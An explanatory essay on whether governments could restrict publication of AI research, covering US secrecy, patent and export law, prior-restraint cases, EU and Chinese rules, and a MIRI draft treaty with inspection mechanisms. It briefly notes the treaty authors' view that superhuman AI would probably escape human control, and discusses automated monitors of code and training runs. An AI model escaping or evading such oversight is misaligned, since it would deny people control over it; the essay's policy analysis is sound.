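In December 2026 the NSA reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. It isn't clear that the agency could have ordered them to. American officials have legal powers to keep private people's ideas secret, but Congress wrote them with bombs, patents and exports in mind, and they barely apply to a paper on how to train a model.

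### What American law already covers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 goes furthest, because it applies to whole subjects regardless of who does the research. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, the current version covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the restriction on publishing it applies from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has no government funding or security clearance. Congress relaxed the rules in 1954 to allow a civilian nuclear industry. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires officials to declassify information that can be published "without undue risk" to national defence.

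If an AI model produced a new nuclear bomb design, the design would presumably be born secret too, because the definition doesn't depend on who created it. The method for training the model would not be born secret, even if the model was dangerous.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any technology, but only if someone applies for a patent. Defence agencies review patent applications and can have the Patent Office impose a secrecy order, even on an entirely private invention. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* explains that the mildest orders only forbid export, while the strictest forbid all disclosure. The Federation reported that in fiscal 2017 the office imposed 132 new orders, including 39 on private inventors in whose work the government had no stake, and lifted 28, leaving 5,784 in force. The total had risen to 6,471 by the end of fiscal 2024. The government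 has not released its current criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether any of these orders concern AI.

In 1978 the NSA used the Invention Secrecy Act to obtain secrecy orders against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed a cipher device, and a group of inventors in Seattle who had built a voice scrambler. Both orders became public, and the government withdrew them within months. The House Committee on Government Operations later examined invention secrecy, public cryptography and atomic Restricted Data in a single report.

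An AI developer can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. If it does apply, officials have to intervene before it publishes its research. Google filed its first patent application for the transformer in May 2017, less than a month before it posted the paper.

Export controls look more promising, because the Commerce Department can add a technology to its control list without asking Congress. The rules cover information as well as goods. If an American company explains a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer in its California office, the law treats the conversation as an export to China (a "deemed export"), and the company needs a licence. But the rules exempt published technology and the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Research counts as fundamental, whether basic or applied, if people ordinarily share such results widely and the researchers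 have not accepted secrecy for commercial or security reasons.

A company may therefore need a licence to tell one foreign engineer something it could post online for everyone. The same difficulty arose over sending the bird flu papers only to a chosen list. Programmers exploited the exemption in the 1990s, when the government restricted exports of encryption software but not of books. They printed the source code of PGP, an email encryption program, in books, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages to turn it back into software.

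The exemption for fundamental research follows a policy that President Reagan set in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Three years earlier, Defense Department objections had led scientists to withdraw more than 100 unclassified papers from an optics conference in San Diego. The directive states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Under the directive, the government should classify research if national security requires secrecy, and otherwise should not restrict it.

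NSDD-189 protects universities more than frontier developers. It concerns federally funded research, and it distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research, which is most of what OpenAI or Anthropic does. It is only a presidential policy, so another president could replace it.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, with exceptions for many companies from allied countries. The rule exempted published weights and the weights of any model less capable than the best published one. It did not cover the methods for making models. On 13 May, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

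### A magazine and a student

The US government has rarely asked a court to stop a scientific publication. It did so in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret". Morland had no clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data.

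American courts presume that such a ban, which lawyers call a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Courts still use a test from one of the opinions in that case, which allows a ban only if publication will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. The judge in *The Progressive*'s case thought the article met this test and granted an injunction.

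Morland's article described a few principles, chiefly that radiation from a fission bomb could compress a separate fusion stage. The judge didn't think it was a set of instructions, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". An AI developer's competitors would get very similar help from a list of training ideas that failed.

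The injunction lasted about six months. During that time, a researcher found a report with some of the same information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put it by mistake. In September, another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter that revealed much of the secret, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ever ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

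Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley in the early 1990s, wrote an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish both a paper and the source code. The rules of the time classed encryption as a munition, and the State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint. In 1999, two of three appeal judges agreed. The full appeal court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing.

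Neither case settles whether governments could restrict AI publication. One judge blocked a publication about the hydrogen bomb, the most destructive weapon in existence, and the case ended before a higher court reviewed his decision. Bernstein's victories persuaded later judges that code can be speech, but those rulings don't bind other courts, and judges have since upheld several restrictions on software because of what the software does.

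### Could Congress classify AI research?

Mark and Scher considered in 2025 how the First Amendment would apply to an American law classifying AI research. They expect it to protect training algorithms, because people write, read and argue about them. Model weights probably get less protection, since people don't use trillions of numbers to communicate ideas to each other. The government would therefore find it hardest to suppress a principle that fits in three sentences and easiest to suppress a terabyte of weights. The principle is also harder to protect from theft.

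They conclude that a classification scheme would be a classic prior restraint and would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test. In September 2025 they wrote that AI had not yet demonstrated any such destruction. The government would now have more evidence to show a judge, including the break-in at Hugging Face and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in cryptography. A paper explaining how to exploit those weaknesses might well meet the test, because the damage would follow directly and nobody could recall the paper. A paper describing a more efficient training method almost certainly would not, because someone would first have to build a model with the method and then misuse the model.

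Mark and Scher think the government has a better chance in court if it licenses the release of models. Courts accept licensing when it has clear standards, quick decisions and judicial review, and when officials bear the burden of justifying a refusal. The Supreme Court has also accepted less immediate dangers as grounds for some restrictions on speech. In 2010 it upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that either group in the case planned an attack on the United States. But licensing a model's release would not stop its developer from publishing how it was made.

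Officials also couldn't create a classification scheme by themselves. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress for any regulation of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher think AI plainly qualifies. Even with that authority, an agency would be slow. Just getting approval to put the same questions to ten or more companies can take up to 208 days by their account, though the stages they list add up to 268. By comparison, OpenAI's method for o1 stayed secret for about 130 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from most of these procedures.

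Enforcement is also difficult, because prosecuting a leak may mean confirming or revealing the secret in open court. Mark and Scher note that officials often prefer to discipline the leaker quietly.

The government can avoid some of these problems by getting researchers to agree to secrecy beforehand. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a contract that required a former CIA officer, Frank Snepp, to submit his writing for review, and he lost the profits from a book he had published without permission. An agency could attach similar terms to a grant, a security clearance or time on a government computer. These terms wouldn't bind researchers who want nothing from the government, and most frontier AI research is privately funded.

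Purely voluntary review has a poor record. In the 1980s the NSA persuaded many cryptographers to send it their papers before publication. In 1989 it objected to a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography who was then at Xerox. Xerox agreed to hold the paper back, but someone with a copy gave it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

### Europe and China

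European export law resembles American law but has a narrower exemption for research. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation does not control information in the public domain or "basic scientific research", which it defines as work that seeks fundamental principles and is not mainly aimed at a practical goal. Much AI research would not qualify, because it aims to produce a better model. A Dutch court took a strict view in 2013, upholding a demand that Ron Fouchier get a licence before sending his bird flu paper abroad, but a higher court later set the ruling aside on procedural grounds. Even without the exemption, an unpublished training method would need a licence only if it were on the control list, which does not include general methods for training language models.

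The EU's AI Act mostly promotes disclosure. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and give regulators technical documentation on request. Regulators must keep trade secrets confidential. The Act does not cover models developed solely for scientific research. National governments keep their powers over defence secrets and sensitive patents.

Chinese officials have much more power to restrict publication than American officials do. They can classify scientific results under the state secrets law, and they keep a list of technologies that companies may not export without permission. In August 2020 they added several AI technologies to the list, including personalised content recommendation, which commentators took as a way to block a forced sale of TikTok. The Chinese constitution guarantees freedom of speech and of scientific research, but the courts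 cannot strike down a law for violating it. Even so, Chinese companies have published more of their engineering detail than American companies near the frontier. The law isn't what has kept American methods secret, and Chinese developers have published because it suits them and the government has so far allowed it.

### A treaty against research

A ban in one country would leave researchers elsewhere free to publish, so the most far-reaching proposal is a treaty, from MIRI, the institute that stopped publishing most of its research in 2018. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a complete draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks would probably escape human control, and they want the United States and China to lead a halt that could last for decades.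 They acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist.

The draft would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, about a quarter of its estimate of what DeepSeek used for R1. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

Article VIII of the draft would restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across scattered computers, and improvements in AI chips and chip manufacturing. Research on a particular application, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. An international technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled, meaning it could continue under supervision, or prohibited. Governments would have to make sure that nobody in their territory helped with prohibited research, including by funding, hosting,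 supervising, teaching or publishing it.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They include it in their proposal because limits on computing power would become less effective as methods improved. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that could stay outside the monitored facilities, would take about five years to complete a run of $10^{24}$ operations if each chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. After four years of the threefold yearly improvement they cite, the same result would take $3^4 = 81$ times fewer operations, so the cluster could finish in about 22 days while complying with every limit on chips.

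They also fear sudden jumps in progress. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Another idea like it could arrive with little warning, and an entirely different approach to AI might need few chips from the start. If they are right, a government could slow AI progress for a few years without stopping the spread of principles, but to stop progress it would have to stop the spread of both principles and chips.

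Some advocates of restrictions would start with domestic publication and funding. They argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep a job, so much of the work would stop once it was no longer respectable or paid. They point to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and to a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

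Restrictions on AI would probably be harder to achieve than the comparison with Asilomar suggests. The biologists there agreed to limits on particular experiments and could expect to resume most of the work under safety rules. AI researchers would be giving up the main work of their field, and some would also lose stock worth millions. Governments also have less control through funding than they do in biology or nuclear physics, because they would have to stop private investors rather than withdraw their own grants.

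### Could inspectors find forbidden research?

Signatories would want proof that the others had stopped. Scher, who also co-wrote the draft treaty and the legal study, lists 28 mechanisms that could help provide it. Some are old, such as whistleblowers, interviews and search warrants. Others would need technology that isn't ready, such as AI systems that read a company's code and report only violations. He includes polygraphs, although American scientists have not found them reliable for screening. Five of the 28, such as teaching researchers the rules, don't verify compliance in the usual sense, but he thinks they would still make countries more confident in it.

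| Possible violator | Why it would be hard to catch | What might work |
|---|---|---|
| A secret state project | Strong security, and perhaps its own hidden data centre | Informers, spies, inspections at short notice |
| A known AI company | Its permitted work looks much like the forbidden kind | Resident auditors, automated review of its code and training runs |
| Academics and others with few resources | Many people, little equipment | Watching what they publish, and the threat of prosecution |

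Researchers in the bottom row might be easier to find than the table suggests, because people who break a ban out of conviction often want people to read their work. But by the time inspectors find the paper, many others will already have read it.

To prevent that, organisations and researchers whose work came close to the forbidden kind would submit their results for review before publishing them. An automated classifier could clear most of them quickly. Computer scientists would have to give up some habits, such as developing their code in public, which publishes each day's work as it happens. Scher would also have them register research plans in advance, mainly to catch accidental violations before they happened.

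Theory is the hardest kind of research to detect, because someone working out a better training method on paper leaves no physical trace. Barnett's figures suggest that about half of recent innovations could be tested on one server with eight H100s, which draws about 10 kilowatts at most, roughly as much as a home electric car charger. Scher considers equipment on that scale effectively undetectable. A cluster of 16,000 H100s is easier to detect because it draws more than 20 megawatts, needs industrial cooling, and has suppliers and staff who know about it.

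A ban would therefore catch people more often when they try to prove that an idea works than when they come up with it. A hidden team with eight chips might have a dozen promising methods but no way to tell which would work at scale. Scher proposes that inspectors check the code of training runs on monitored clusters for new methods, so that the hidden team couldn't use those clusters to test its methods or apply the ones that worked. These inspections wouldn't help against a state with a large secret data centre, which he considers the most difficult problem.

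Scher expects the law to do a good deal without perfect detection, because companies and investors avoid serious crimes. He guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. What that would buy depends on how progress responds to effort. If methods now improve threefold a year and a fraction $s$ of the effort remains, the years needed for a tenfold saving in compute are

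$$\frac{\ln 10}{s^{k}\,\ln 3}$$

where $k$ is 1 if progress is proportional to effort, and less than 1 if researchers now duplicate much of each other's work. The value of one half below is only an illustration.

| Effort remaining | Years to a tenfold saving, $k=1$ | Years to a tenfold saving, $k=1/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 21 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 210 | 21 |

On a pessimistic estimate, progress that would otherwise take two years would take less than seven under a worldwide ban with criminal penalties. The people who continued despite the ban might also be unusually determined, or work for a government.

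The calculation assumes that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do much or all of it by the time any treaty takes effect. These systems are easy to copy, the threat of prison doesn't deter them, and using a model to think through research ideas takes far fewer chips than training a large one. A secret project would then no longer need to recruit experts who might talk. One advantage he sees is that people would object less to intrusive monitoring of machines than of scientists.

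### Objections

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rejected this whole approach in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that knowledge of how to build capable models is already so widespread that containing it would take unprecedented international coordination, and that governments should instead prepare society to withstand misuse. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers may get dangerous tools before defenders are ready, and that some threats, perhaps including biological weapons, may have no affordable defence. The disagreement is partly about aims. If research slowly leaks out despite a ban, the ban is nearly useless against a criminal who needs only last year's methods, but it might still delay the most advanced systems.

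The powers needed to enforce a ban would also be useful to an oppressive government. Officials would track where researchers work, read their drafts and search their computers. Scher and colleagues accept that someone could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse, because one company might build a superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This argument works only for readers who think such a system is likely soon, since anyone else would be giving up a real freedom to avoid a danger they doubt. Scher also warns that carelessly designed verification could be used for political repression and to suppress legitimate research. He prefers whistleblowers where they are enough, because they are hard to use against the public.

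The boundary of forbidden research would be hard to keep fixed. If a hospital's researchers invented a better optimizer for a model that reads X-rays, the application would be legal and even encouraged under Article VIII. But if the optimizer also trained language models with half the compute, the paper would describe a restricted method. The technical body would have to redraw the categories as the field changed, and each new discovery about what helps general AI would give it a reason to restrict more. The experience with invention secrecy isn't encouraging. The Federation of American Scientists found that more patent applications were under secrecy orders in 2018 than at any time in over two decades, and the public still couldn't see the rules. Scher and colleagues hope the restriction can be narrow, with negligible damage outside AI, but concede that it may have to be "somewhat broad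 within AI".

Safety research would suffer too, although the halt is meant to make time for it. A cautious reviewer could reasonably withhold interpretability results and methods like training from human feedback, because both have also helped people build better models. Under the draft, such work could continue as controlled research, but fewer critics would see it.

Finally, the reviewers would become a target. Under the draft, every signatory sends a representative to the division that reviews controlled research, and the technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. American and Chinese officials would therefore have access to the best unpublished methods of each other's companies. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. Automated review that reported only violations would reduce the exposure,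 if both governments trusted the software. They might care less about exposure after a halt, when neither side could legally use a better training method, but each would still have to worry that the other might withdraw from the agreement with a copy of its methods.
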